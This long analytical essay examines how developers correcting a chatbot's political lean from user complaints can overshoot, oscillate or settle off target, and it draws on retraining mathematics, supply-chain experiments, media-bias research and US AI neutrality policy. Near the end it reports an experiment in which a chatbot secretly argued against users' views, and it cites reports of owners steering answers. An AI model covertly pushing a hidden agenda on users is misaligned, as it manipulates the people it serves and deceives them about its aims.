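The condition in *Performative Prediction* limits how much the model can influence its own data. In July 2026 Moritz Hardt, one of that paper's co-authors, published an exact condition for a simpler system in which the influence can be strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average of the new training data is

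a × S + c × M

where S is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, M is the current model's output, and a and c are the weights on each. The developer can also add a penalty, δ, which discourages large outputs by pulling the model towards zero. Minimising squared error with this penalty gives

next M = (a × S + c × M) / (1 + δ)

The model's resting value is therefore a × S / (1 + δ − c), and each round multiplies the model's distance from it by c / (1 + δ). Unless the model starts at that value, retraining converges if and only if the absolute value of c is less than 1 + δ.

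Hardt's example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. Video quality is the stable signal, but a high prediction also increases watch time because the site displays the video more prominently. Without a penalty, this positive feedback could grow without limit. With a large enough penalty, retraining eventually ranks the videos by quality, even if display accounts for 90% of clicks and quality for only 10%.

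This result is reassuring for a video site, which mainly needs to rank its videos correctly, but less so for political lean. With a penalty, Hardt's guarantee covers only the direction of the stable signal, not its size. On a left–right scale, direction only means which side of zero the model should be on, and a developer also cares how far from zero it is.

Complaints fit into Hardt's equation easily. Let P∗ again be the lean that users prefer on average. A relative preference asks for a change of P∗ − M, and a developer with gain k moves the model by that share of it, to

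M + k × (P∗ − M), which equals k × P∗ + (1 − k) × M

So S is P∗, a is k, and c is 1 − k. Without a penalty, the model converges if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, that is, if k is between 0 and 2. This is the same limit as in the simplest case above, and the resting value is P∗, as it should be.

### Mistaking a direction for a position

The model's lean can instead swing back and forth if the developer treats "further right" as a position for the model to adopt. Suppose users prefer a lean of +6 and the model is at −10, so they ask for it to move 16 points to the right. The developer misreads the request as a target position and trains a model with a lean of +16. Users now want it 10 points further left, so the developer trains a model with a lean of −10, which is where it started, and the cycle repeats.

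In Hardt's equation the new data are now P∗ − M, so c is −1 and the model swings forever unless it starts at +3, halfway between 0 and the +6 that users want. At +3, users ask for three more points to the right, the developer reads this as "be at +3", and the model doesn't move.

A penalty stops the swing but doesn't fix the mistake. With δ = 1, the lean goes from −10 to +8, −1, +3.5 and +1.25 before eventually settling at +2. In general, the lean settles at P∗ / (2 + δ), so a stronger penalty makes it settle sooner but further from P∗. The developer might think the problem is solved because the model has stopped changing. But users would keep asking for four more points to the right, and steady complaints from one side would be a clue that something was wrong.

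A company could make this mistake more easily through training examples than with actual numbers, where it seems unlikely. Staff who receive many complaints that a chatbot is too left-wing might collect right-wing answers for it to imitate, and choose more strongly right-wing ones when the complaints are angrier. The users asked for a change from the current version, but the examples set a political position for the model to match.

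Training on human preferences carries a similar risk. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines repeated rounds of the reward-model training described in the first section, which researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose all the answers in one round lie between −12 and −8, and the raters' ideal is 0. They will pick the answer further to the right every time. The training data then contains no examples of answers that are too right-wing, so the reward model may learn that further right is always better. Fine-tuning could then move the chatbot well past 0, and the next round of comparisons would teach the reward model that further left is always better. Including answers from both sides of the target in every round would reduce this risk.

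RLHF also includes a penalty, but unlike Hardt's, it discourages the model from moving far from the version at which fine-tuning began, whatever that version's lean. As a simplification, suppose the penalty is a squared distance on the left–right scale, the target is 0, the original model is at −10, the gain is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. If the developer goes back to the original model at the start of every round, the penalty keeps pulling each new version towards −10, and the lean settles at −2. If each round starts from the latest version instead, the penalty only reduces the gain from 0.8 to 0.67, and the lean reaches 0. Two developers with identical complaints and penalties could therefore end up with different leans because they start each round from different saved copies of the model.

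### People forget the corrections they have already made

Engineers could in principle allow for delays, but experiments suggest that people are bad at this, even when the task is simple and they know about the delay.

The best-known evidence comes from the Beer Distribution Game, a management exercise that Sterman (1987) analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. Four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place an order of their own, which takes several weeks to arrive. Spare stock costs money, and running out costs twice as much. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

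Sterman analyzed 11 games, with 44 players, after discarding games with serious bookkeeping errors. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Stocks ran out and then piled up, in swings that lasted about 21 weeks. Orders at the factory reached an average peak of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight.

To find out why, Sterman fitted the ordering rule to each player's decisions and estimated how much they accounted for beer they had ordered but not yet received. On average they counted 34% of it, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds. One factory manager ignored it. Facing a shortage, this player ordered about two-thirds of the missing stock each week for three weeks before any of it arrived, and ended up with far too much. Another counted all of it and corrected 35% of the shortage each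 week. That factory's orders varied less than the orders coming in, which steadied the supply chain.

The best settings in Sterman's simulations combined full attention to outstanding orders with a gain of 1. So a large correction isn't necessarily reckless if the person making it remembers the earlier ones. The same applies to a chatbot. In the example with a one-round delay and a gain of 0.8, the developer has already moved the model eight points to the right when more complaints arrive about the version at −10. If the developer accounts for those eight points, the remaining error is only −2, and it moves the model another 1.6 points. The lean goes from −10 to −2 to −0.4, as it would with no delay. This requires the developer to know how far its last correction actually moved the model.

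After the game, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some could hardly believe the real figures. An AI company seems likely to make the same mistake. If complaints came from the left one month and the right the next, staff might decide that the public was impossible to please, even though users were reacting quite consistently to the company's own changes.

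A classroom game with a one-dollar stake is limited evidence about how companies behave. Sterman found it hard to believe that real managers forget what they have on order. He thought the problem in the wider economy was that many competing firms place orders without knowing each other's plans. Something similar could happen inside one AI company. Suppose the people who write the system prompt and the people who run fine-tuning each set out to remove 80% of the same error. Either correction would be sensible alone, but their combined gain is 1.6, so a model at −10 ends up at +6.

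Better information about demand doesn't eliminate the swings. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran a version of the game in which every player knew how likely each possible customer order was. They also removed the usual business reasons for erratic ordering, but the swings still appeared. By analogy, a developer with an excellent survey of what users want could still overshoot if it lost track of its own recent changes.

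Giving the job to an AI system doesn't seem to help either. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reviews research in which language models placed the orders, and reports that they also fail to count all the stock on its way. In one of those studies, the models' orders varied widely when researchers ran the same game again. A company that used an AI agent to turn complaints into system-prompt edits would probably have to give it a record of earlier edits and tell it to allow for them.

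### Where the equations stop fitting

These equations assume that politics has one dimension, that the response to an error is proportional to its size, and that the target doesn't change. None of these assumptions fully holds for real chatbots.

Training a model on one subject can affect its answers on another. Suppose a developer corrects a chatbot on tax and immigration separately, with a gain of 1.4 on each. Either correction alone would produce shrinking swings, but each also shifts the other subject by half as much. If both subjects start at −10, each moves 14 points from its own correction and another seven from the other one, reaching +11. In the next round both go to −12.1. Hardt's general condition for a system with several dimensions to settle is that every pattern of errors across them must shrink, and a developer who checks the subjects one at a time can miss a pattern that grows.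 Real models may also respond much more strongly on some subjects than on others.

The correction is unlikely to be proportional to the error either. Small errors may attract no complaints, while a large one may produce a scandal and a panicked correction. Suppose the gain is 0.5 for errors of up to five points and 2.5 for anything larger. A model at +4 would settle at the target. A model at +8 would go to −12, then +18, and keep swinging more widely. A company could therefore look competent for years and then lose control after one bad release, with no change in staff or procedures. Complaints are also a noisy measure of the error, so even with a well-chosen gain, the lean will vary slightly around its resting value.

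The target can move too, because users change their minds or a new government wants something different. Hardt shows that if the target and the model's influence on its data repeat in a regular cycle, a model that would otherwise converge settles into a repeating cycle. A chatbot's lean could therefore shift after every election even with a safe gain and no delay.

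## Whose complaints reach the developer, and how are they biased?

The calculations so far mostly assume that complaints accurately reflect the model's error. But complaints come from a minority of users, chiefly those who feel strongly enough to object, and their politics affect how they read an answer. Complaint totals can therefore mislead a developer even if every complaint is sincere and the developer gets the gain and delay right.

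### Where complaints from the two sides cancel

Suppose a chatbot has only two kinds of user. On a scale where the developer's target is 0, left-wing users want a lean of −1 and right-wing users want +1. Both groups complain more as the model moves away from what they want. Let A_L be the number of left-wing users multiplied by their readiness to complain, meaning the average number of complaints each of them sends per point of distance. A_R is the same for right-wing users. If the model's lean is x, somewhere between −1 and +1, the developer receives

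complaints of "too far right" = A_L × (1 + x)

complaints of "too far left" = A_R × (1 − x)

These are equal when

x = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L)

If the two groups are the same size and equally ready to complain, this balance point is 0, the developer's target. If right-wing users are instead three times as ready to complain, it is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or +0.5, so the model settles halfway between the target and the position that right-wing users want. If left-wing users are three times as ready, it settles at −0.5.

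A developer that only wanted fewer complaints would do worse, because moving the model away from the target would look like progress. If A_L is 1,000 and A_R is 3,000, the model receives 4,000 complaints at the target, 3,000 at the balance point, and 2,000 at +1, where all of them come from the left.

These figures depend on complaints growing in proportion to distance. If they grew with the square of the distance, the balance point would be about +0.27, still on the side of the people who complain more readily.

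Differences in group size can also move the balance point, and whether that is a fault depends on the developer's target. If 70% of users are left-wing and everyone is equally ready to complain, the model settles at −0.4, the average of what its users want. That would suit a developer trying to please its average user, but not one aiming for political neutrality. It is harder to think of a target that justifies giving people extra weight because they complain more.

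Complaints from both sides show only that the model is somewhere between the two groups. In this example, both sides complain at every lean between −1 and +1, so a model at +0.9 would still receive 300 complaints that it was too left-wing, along with 1,900 that it was too right-wing. Even equal numbers would show only that the model is at the balance point. Anger from both sides therefore does not show that an AI company is doing something right, though journalists often make that argument about their own work and a company could easily do the same.

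The developer can learn more from how complaint counts change. Suppose an update moves the model to the right, and complaints of "too far right" rise by 100 while complaints of "too far left" fall by 300. A_R must then be three times A_L, wherever the model started. If the developer counted each "too far left" complaint as a third of a complaint, the totals would balance at 0. This works only if nothing else changed, such as the number of users or the political news.

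### Why a fair answer can look hostile

People with strong views tend to think that neutral coverage favours their opponents, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), in which 144 Stanford students watched American television news about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. The groups also remembered the coverage differently. Pro-Arab students recalled that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16%.

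Partisans who knew more about the conflict saw more bias, so a developer can't assume that well-informed complaints are free of the effect. The experiment doesn't prove that the coverage was neutral, though, because one of the two groups, but not both, could have been right.

Later studies found the effect in coverage of many other subjects. Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim combined 34 of them in *Is the Media Biased Against Me?* (2011) and found a moderate average correlation of about 0.30.

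The effect also depends on where people think a text comes from. In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (2004), Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave supporters and opponents of genetically modified food the same text, presented either as a newspaper article or as a student's essay. Readers on both sides saw hostile bias in the newspaper article but not in the essay. The researchers thought this was because a newspaper can influence a large audience.

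It isn't obvious which of these a chatbot resembles. Its answer appears in a private conversation, but users know that millions of other people use it. The same answer may seem fair to the person who asked for it and hostile to someone who sees it in a viral screenshot. People may also trust machines to be impartial. Joshua Cloudy, Jaime Banks and Nicholas Bowman reported in *The Str(AI)ght Scoop* (2021) that labelling a news story as written by an AI journalist made readers perceive less bias, because it prompted them to think of machines as objective. The study predates ChatGPT, and arguments about "woke" and right-wing chatbots may have weakened this trust since.

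The balance-point formula can include the hostile media effect. Suppose each group perceives the model as h points further from its own side than it really is. The balance point becomes

x = (1 + h) × (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L)

If the two groups are equally large and equally ready to complain, it stays at 0, although the developer receives more complaints from both. If right-wing users are three times as ready to complain and h is 0.5, it moves from +0.5 to +0.75. So a misperception that is equally strong on both sides still makes an existing imbalance worse. The misperception also means that right-wing users would keep complaining about a model at +1, even though that is where they want it.

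### Who bothers to complain

Even without any misperception, people who volunteer an opinion are a biased sample of those who have one. In *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (2006), Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang looked at an album whose Amazon reviews were mostly very good or very bad. When they asked a group of students to rate it, the ratings clustered around the middle. Evidently, people with moderate opinions seldom wrote reviews.

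Political letters show a similar pattern, and one side may also write more of them. *Electoral Myth and Reality* (Philip Converse, Aage Clausen and Warren Miller, 1965), a study of the 1964 American presidential election, found that only about 15% of adults had ever written to a public official and roughly 3% had written two-thirds of the letters. Supporters of Barry Goldwater, the conservative Republican candidate, were much more common among letter writers than among voters. A politician who judged public opinion by these letters would have expected a far better result for Goldwater, who lost by more than 20 percentage points.

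The side that complains more readily could easily be the left rather than the right in another country or decade, or on another chatbot. A developer needs to find out which side it is among its own users, and it can't tell from the complaints alone unless the model's lean changes.

An organised campaign can distort the totals much further. The US broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, received fewer than 350 indecency complaints a year in 2000 and 2001, about 14,000 in 2002 and more than 240,000 in 2003. Its chairman, Michael Powell, cited the increase as a sign of public concern. Todd Shields reported in Mediaweek's *Activists Dominate Content Complaints* (2004) that, by the commission's own estimate, one group, the Parents Television Council, had generated 99.8% of the 2003 complaints.

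The FCC proposed a fine of about $1.2 million over an episode of a Fox reality show, citing 159 complaints. The writer Jeff Jarvis obtained copies through a freedom-of-information request and found only 90 complaints, from 23 people, and all but two were virtually identical (*The Shocking Truth About the FCC*, 2004).

People who send a form letter may mean what it says, and a campaign can draw attention to a real fault, but the number of letters is a poor measure of how large the fault is or how many people noticed it. Counting individual senders and grouping identical texts would have exposed this problem in 2004. Those methods would help less now, because a campaigner can ask a chatbot to write a thousand complaints that all sound different.

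A campaign also lacks the thermostatic feedback that makes complaints useful, because it may send the same number of complaints whatever the developer does. Suppose A_L and A_R are both 1,000, so the balance point is 0. If a campaign adds 1,000 complaints of "too far left" every round, the balance point moves to +0.5. If it adds 3,000 a round instead, the balance point moves to +1.5, which is further right than the right-wing users want. A left-wing campaign of that size would move it to −1.5.

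### Complaints that follow a speech

Politicians can raise the number of complaints without any change in the product. *Elite Cues and Media Bias in Presidential Campaigns* (Mark Watts, David Domke and colleagues, 1999) examined the American elections of 1988, 1992 and 1996. More people came to believe that the news media had a liberal bias, but the study found that coverage of the candidates had been fairly balanced. Belief in liberal bias rose and fell with the number of news reports about accusations of bias. Most of these accusations came from conservative politicians and commentators. A study of three campaigns can't rule out other explanations, and journalists may have reported more accusations because more of the public already agreed with them.

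The left has also accused the media of bias. The idea that the media are structurally biased developed on the left in the 1930s and 1940s and later moved to the right, according to Flux's *How the Myth of Liberal Media Bias Warped American Politics* (2026), an interview about a book on the subject.

Vice President JD Vance made a similar accusation about AI in a speech in Alabama on December 1, 2026. He said that the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", are extremely secular and extremely progressive. He argued that without accountability to the public, they will build their worldview into every answer and filter the information people see. As an example, he said Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive,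 secular views* (2026) gives no source for the incident other than Vance.

Parker Molloy (2026) replied four days later in the New Republic with *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, treating the speech as a new version of an old tactic and objecting that Vance made an exception for "the one guy who’s been caught doing it". CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* reports that Musk has publicly acknowledged intervening when Grok's answers upset him.

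Khetan and Khetan found mostly left-of-centre scores, which fits Vance's concern about the direction of the lean but doesn't show that anyone intended it. Molloy is right that an owner's deliberate interventions are the clearest example of what Vance says he fears, but Musk's conduct doesn't show whether other companies' models are neutral.

Someone who heard Vance's speech might complain on Wednesday about a model that seemed fine on Monday, and a reader of Molloy's article might start complaining about Grok. Suppose the two sides start out equally ready to complain, and a speech makes right-wing users twice as ready. The lean at which complaints balance moves from 0 to +0.33, then back as users forget the speech. If a left-wing politician then attacks the same company, with the same effect on left-wing users, it moves to −0.33. A developer that followed the complaints would shift its model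 back and forth, although neither the users' preferred lean nor the quality of the answers had changed.

The developer could compare the number of complaints about the same version of the model just before and just after a speech. If the number jumps, a new lean can't be the cause, because the model hasn't changed. But some of the new complaints may be about an old fault that users hadn't noticed, so the developer shouldn't discard them all.

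### When the answer was right

Some users complain about answers that are true. A chatbot will annoy some people on the right if it says that human activity has caused nearly all recent global warming, and some on the left if it says that rifles account for a small share of American gun murders. If the developer treats these complaints as evidence of political lean, it will change answers that were already correct.

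People may see a claim as partisan even when it is labelled as fact. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. The survey didn't measure whether fact-checkers actually do. But it suggests that if a chatbot started checking users' political claims, Republicans would complain much more than Democrats, even if every check was correct.

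The America.gov chatbot switched from giving an accurate answer about the 2020 election to giving no answer. If objections caused the switch, it shows what a correction based on user complaints might look like. A left–right score might record the change as a move towards the centre, even though users were getting less information.

For this reason, a developer needs to check whether an answer is correct before asking which side disliked it. A developer can do this for a murder statistic, but it is much harder for the many complaints about slant that concern which facts the model mentioned or how much space it gave them.

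### Complaints in federal contracts

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets separate requirements for truth and neutrality in the language models that US agencies buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral, and developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in their answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

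The neutrality rule is therefore partly about intention, which a user can't see. Someone who reports an answer as slanted may have found a deliberate choice, an accident of the training data or an accurate statement they dislike.

In his December 2025 memo, M-26-04, Vought told agencies how to apply the order. He gave them until March 11, 2026 to write the principles into their procurement policies and set up a way for their own staff to report violations. He also divided the information agencies seek from suppliers into two tiers. The minimum tier includes an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, user guidance and a way for users to send feedback. The results of bias evaluations, such as tests with paired prompts, are in a higher tier that agencies can request if they think they need it. Vought added that models used by the public may call for more documentation.

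An agency can thus meet the minimum with a complaints inbox and without measuring slant. It would then roughly know the formula's two complaint totals but not x, so it couldn't tell a biased model from a biased set of complainants. Even a modest set of paired prompts would help. There may be practical reasons for not requiring measurement, since an inbox is cheap and agencies buy many products through resellers who know little about how the model works.

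Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that complaints usually go only to the supplier, which then decides whether to change anything, and that other users may never learn that someone else has had the same problem. She wants complaints to be public or to go to the government. Publication would also let outsiders look for complaint campaigns and lopsided totals, although it might encourage such campaigns.

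Hickok also objects that suppliers evaluate their own models and that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most large developers already had contracts when the memo came out.

Hickok's example of weak enforcement is Grok. A coalition that included her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the White House budget office that the model breached the neutrality requirement, citing answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and answers that cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. When Hickok wrote in March 2026, the government was expanding its use of Grok. She is an advocate in this dispute, but the case illustrates that if the people who receive complaints act more readily on those from one side, the balance point moves just as it would if that side complained more often.

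The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

### The FTC's proposed policy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, wants to police chatbots sold to the public, not just those covered by government contracts. On July 1, 2026, it issued a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. The FTC (2026) said these companies could be deceiving consumers in violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act.

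Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the reasoning. Consumers reasonably expect the most accurate answers the technology can give, because companies market their systems as tools for solving problems. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other objective breaks that expectation, whatever its motive. Ordinary errors, including made-up answers, don't count. A company can avoid liability by prominently disclosing its other objectives, but boilerplate is unlikely to be enough.

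The proposal bears directly on complaint-driven correction because its examples of conduct that could raise concerns include changing outputs in response to political or public pressure (Inside Privacy, 2026). A developer would presumably be safe correcting an inaccurate answer after complaints, but could be in trouble for abandoning an accurate one because it made people angry, unless it told its users. In principle, this gives developers a badly needed reason to resist complaints about true statements.

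Somebody has to decide which answers are accurate, and the proposal would give the government a large say in that. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue in a joint comment that a language model has no unaltered version for a developer to return to. Individual statements can be true or false, but making a usable model always involves choosing which answers to prefer. They consider those choices protected speech under the First Amendment and say that the government should not correct the balance of private opinion, even if AI models are skewed.

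Their argument about baselines is strong for questions of emphasis and value but weaker for plain facts. A company that secretly trained its model to give false statistics would struggle to defend itself by saying that all training involves choices. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) replies that fact and opinion can't be separated so easily, and that requiring a disclaimer would compel speech as well as regulate it.

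Other critics doubt that the proposal fits consumer law or would make answers more accurate. Two analysts at the R Street think tank told the commission that it would struggle to prove anyone was deceived, because most language models already carry disclosures about their answers. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the commission wrongly equates removing discrimination with making a system less accurate. A Democratic and a Republican member of Congress jointly asked the commission to protect work that stops models from discriminating against users.

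America First Legal, a conservative group founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the commission to adopt the proposal in full. The group said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models present progressive values as objective truth, and that a reasonable consumer who had seen the companies' advertising wouldn't expect this. People on either side can fairly complain if a company advertises neutrality but deliberately builds in a political lean.

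CyberScoop reports that the commission received more than 300 comments, most of them critical. Like other complaints, these came from people and organisations that chose to send them, so the total is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The arguments are more useful. The most common worry, shared by critics on the left and right, was that this and future administrations could use the policy to reshape models to suit their own views. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories imagine a later commission objecting to what a model says about climate science or vaccine safety.

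The proposal's choice of examples adds to this worry. It cites Anthropic more than half a dozen times, often as an example of ideological bias, but doesn't mention Musk's interventions in Grok.

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. Even if the FTC adopts it, the statement will be guidance on how the FTC interprets existing law, and courts may disagree with that interpretation.

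## Does the audience change while the model is being corrected?

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the same users stay from round to round and want the same things. Real users change their minds between rounds, sometimes because of the chatbot, and some leave. Either change can move the balance point, so a developer may spend months adjusting its model towards a point where complaints no longer cancel out.

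### Opinion moves for outside reasons

Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in the government to regulate AI moved in opposite directions after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults and compared the answers with those from 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats. Across the whole public it rose only from 62% to 67%, because the two parties' shifts partly cancelled out.

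Democrats have also become warier of AI companies than Republicans are. In the same survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful gap. Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans had come to see AI more positively over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

None of these questions was about the political lean of chatbots, but people who distrust a company are probably more willing to complain about its product. If willingness to complain matched the Pew percentages exactly, and the two groups were equally large, the balance point would have moved from 0 to about −0.1 even if the model had not changed, on the scale where left-wing users want −1 and right-wing users want +1.

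Hardt's work on retraining covers a changing audience by letting both the stable signal and the model's influence on its data vary from round to round. He assumes only that the influence always stays safely within the limit for convergence, and proves that the starting point then stops mattering. For example, if two developers serve the same users with a gain of 0.25, and their models start at −10 and +10, the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 2 after eight rounds and 0.2 after sixteen, whatever the users want in the meantime.

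This doesn't mean either model has settled, because both may be shifting with the same users' changing preferences. If those preferences settle, the models do too, but if the preferences keep changing without a pattern, there may be no single point where the models settle.

When users' preferences change in a regular cycle, the gain determines how closely the model follows them. Suppose users alternate between wanting a lean of +4 for eight rounds and −4 for eight rounds. With a gain of 0.25, the model eventually swings between about +3.3 and −3.3, and is still just to the right of zero two corrections after users switch to wanting −4. With a gain of 0.1, it swings only between about +1.6 and −1.6, but takes four corrections to cross zero. A developer that wants to please its current users would prefer the larger gain, while one that wants a lean of zero would prefer the smaller and would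 do better still if it stopped following users' preferences.

If the preferred lean instead moves right by half a point every round, a model with a gain of 0.25 ends up two points behind and stays there. The developer will keep hearing that the model is too left-wing, however many times it moves the model to the right.

Outside changes also make the process harder to measure. Hardt shows that in a fixed environment, a developer can work out where retraining will settle from three consecutive versions. For example, if the lean goes from −8 to −4 to −2, the second change is half the first, so the remaining changes will add up to two points and the model will settle at 0. The developer could then go straight to 0. But suppose users' preferred lean moves from 0 to +2 after the first correction. The third version is then at −1 instead of −2, and the second change is three-quarters of the first.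 Using the same calculation, the developer would now predict that the model will settle at +8, six points to the right of what users want.

A change of government could push a chatbot either way. Voters tend to move away from the president's party, so a model that followed the public might lean slightly against whoever was in power, while officials' complaints might push it the other way. Most companies don't seem to have followed either the public or officials. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

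### Can a chatbot change its users' politics?

If a left-leaning chatbot makes its users more left-wing, some of them will stop complaining about its lean. The developer could then see complaints fall without having corrected anything.

Chatbots can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a written conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses for persuading people. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and the AI models by about 13. The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply, because it disappeared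 when the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds. In another of the team's experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

In those experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.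 The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by an estimated one percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The one-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive three-question measure did show a small effect.

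The chatbot brought its hidden arguments about basic income into only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in that group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the result, because the users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many conversations containing the arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is presumably much less persuasive than a long argument.

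Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and fewer than 6% touched on politics or social issues. People who raise politics tend to have firm opinions, so they are harder to persuade. They are probably also the users most likely to complain.

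Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuading people in the real world as much as it does in studies. This lack of evidence is only a weak sign that real-world persuasion is smaller, since a successful hidden campaign would be hard to spot, but the basic-income experiment gives a good reason to expect that it is.

The same experiment suggests that a politically leaning chatbot does more to make users think it is biased than to change their politics. The hidden arguments shifted opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations and raised users' ratings of the chatbot's bias by 0.12, about three and a half times as much. The open conversation had much larger effects, 0.36 on opinion and 1.28 on perceived bias, but the ratio was nearly the same. Rating a chatbot as biased in a survey is easier than sending a complaint, so the effect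 on actual complaints could be smaller than the effect on ratings.

A simple calculation shows what persuasion does to the loop. Each round, the developer closes a share k of the gap between the model's lean, M, and the lean that users prefer, P∗, by moving the model, and users close a share p by changing their own minds. If k + p is below 1, the gap shrinks steadily, and faster than it would without persuasion. From their starting values, the two sides meet at

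(k × P∗ + p × M) / (k + p)

In the experiment, hidden persuasion moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale over eight weeks. For someone who started two to four points from the position the chatbot argued for, that is about 1–2% of the distance, so 0.02 is a reasonable guess at p. If users want 0, the model starts at −10 and k is 0.5, they meet at −0.4. If k is 0.05, they meet at −2.9.

Persuasion therefore makes the process more stable, but the model settles closer to where it started. At normal gains the effect is small compared with that of the complaints, and a chatbot with an accidental lean would probably persuade people less than one instructed to argue. Persuasion could matter if a developer left a lean in place for years.

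### When dissatisfied users leave

A user who dislikes a chatbot's politics can complain or switch to another chatbot. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Either can warn a company that something is wrong, but the company learns much less from exit about what the problem is, and exit can also remove the people who would have complained. In one of Hirschman's examples, the Nigerian railway customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the railway, which could rely on public money, had little pressure left to improve.

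People who can't leave may complain more. Hirschman thought this helped explain why the Republican Party nominated Goldwater in 1964. The party's most conservative supporters would never vote Democratic, so they put their energy into changing their own party. A chatbot's most persistent critics might likewise be people whose employer or school requires them to use it.

Most people can switch chatbots easily, and in early 2026 many quickly did so for political reasons. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to loosen its safeguards on military use, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. On February 28, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), which used data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Downloads of Claude rose by 51% that day. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after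 Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude had become the most downloaded app in the country. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT recommended Claude and Google's Gemini and strongly advised against Grok, according to Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026).

These figures cover a few days and don't show how many people left for good. The users were objecting to OpenAI's actions, so changing ChatGPT's political answers would probably not have brought them back. Their departure could still have changed whose complaints OpenAI received afterwards.

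Americans have not clearly sorted themselves into left-wing and right-wing chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use a chatbot. In EMI Research Solutions' market-research survey, *From I've heard of that to I use it*, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, so conservatives do not appear to be abandoning it.

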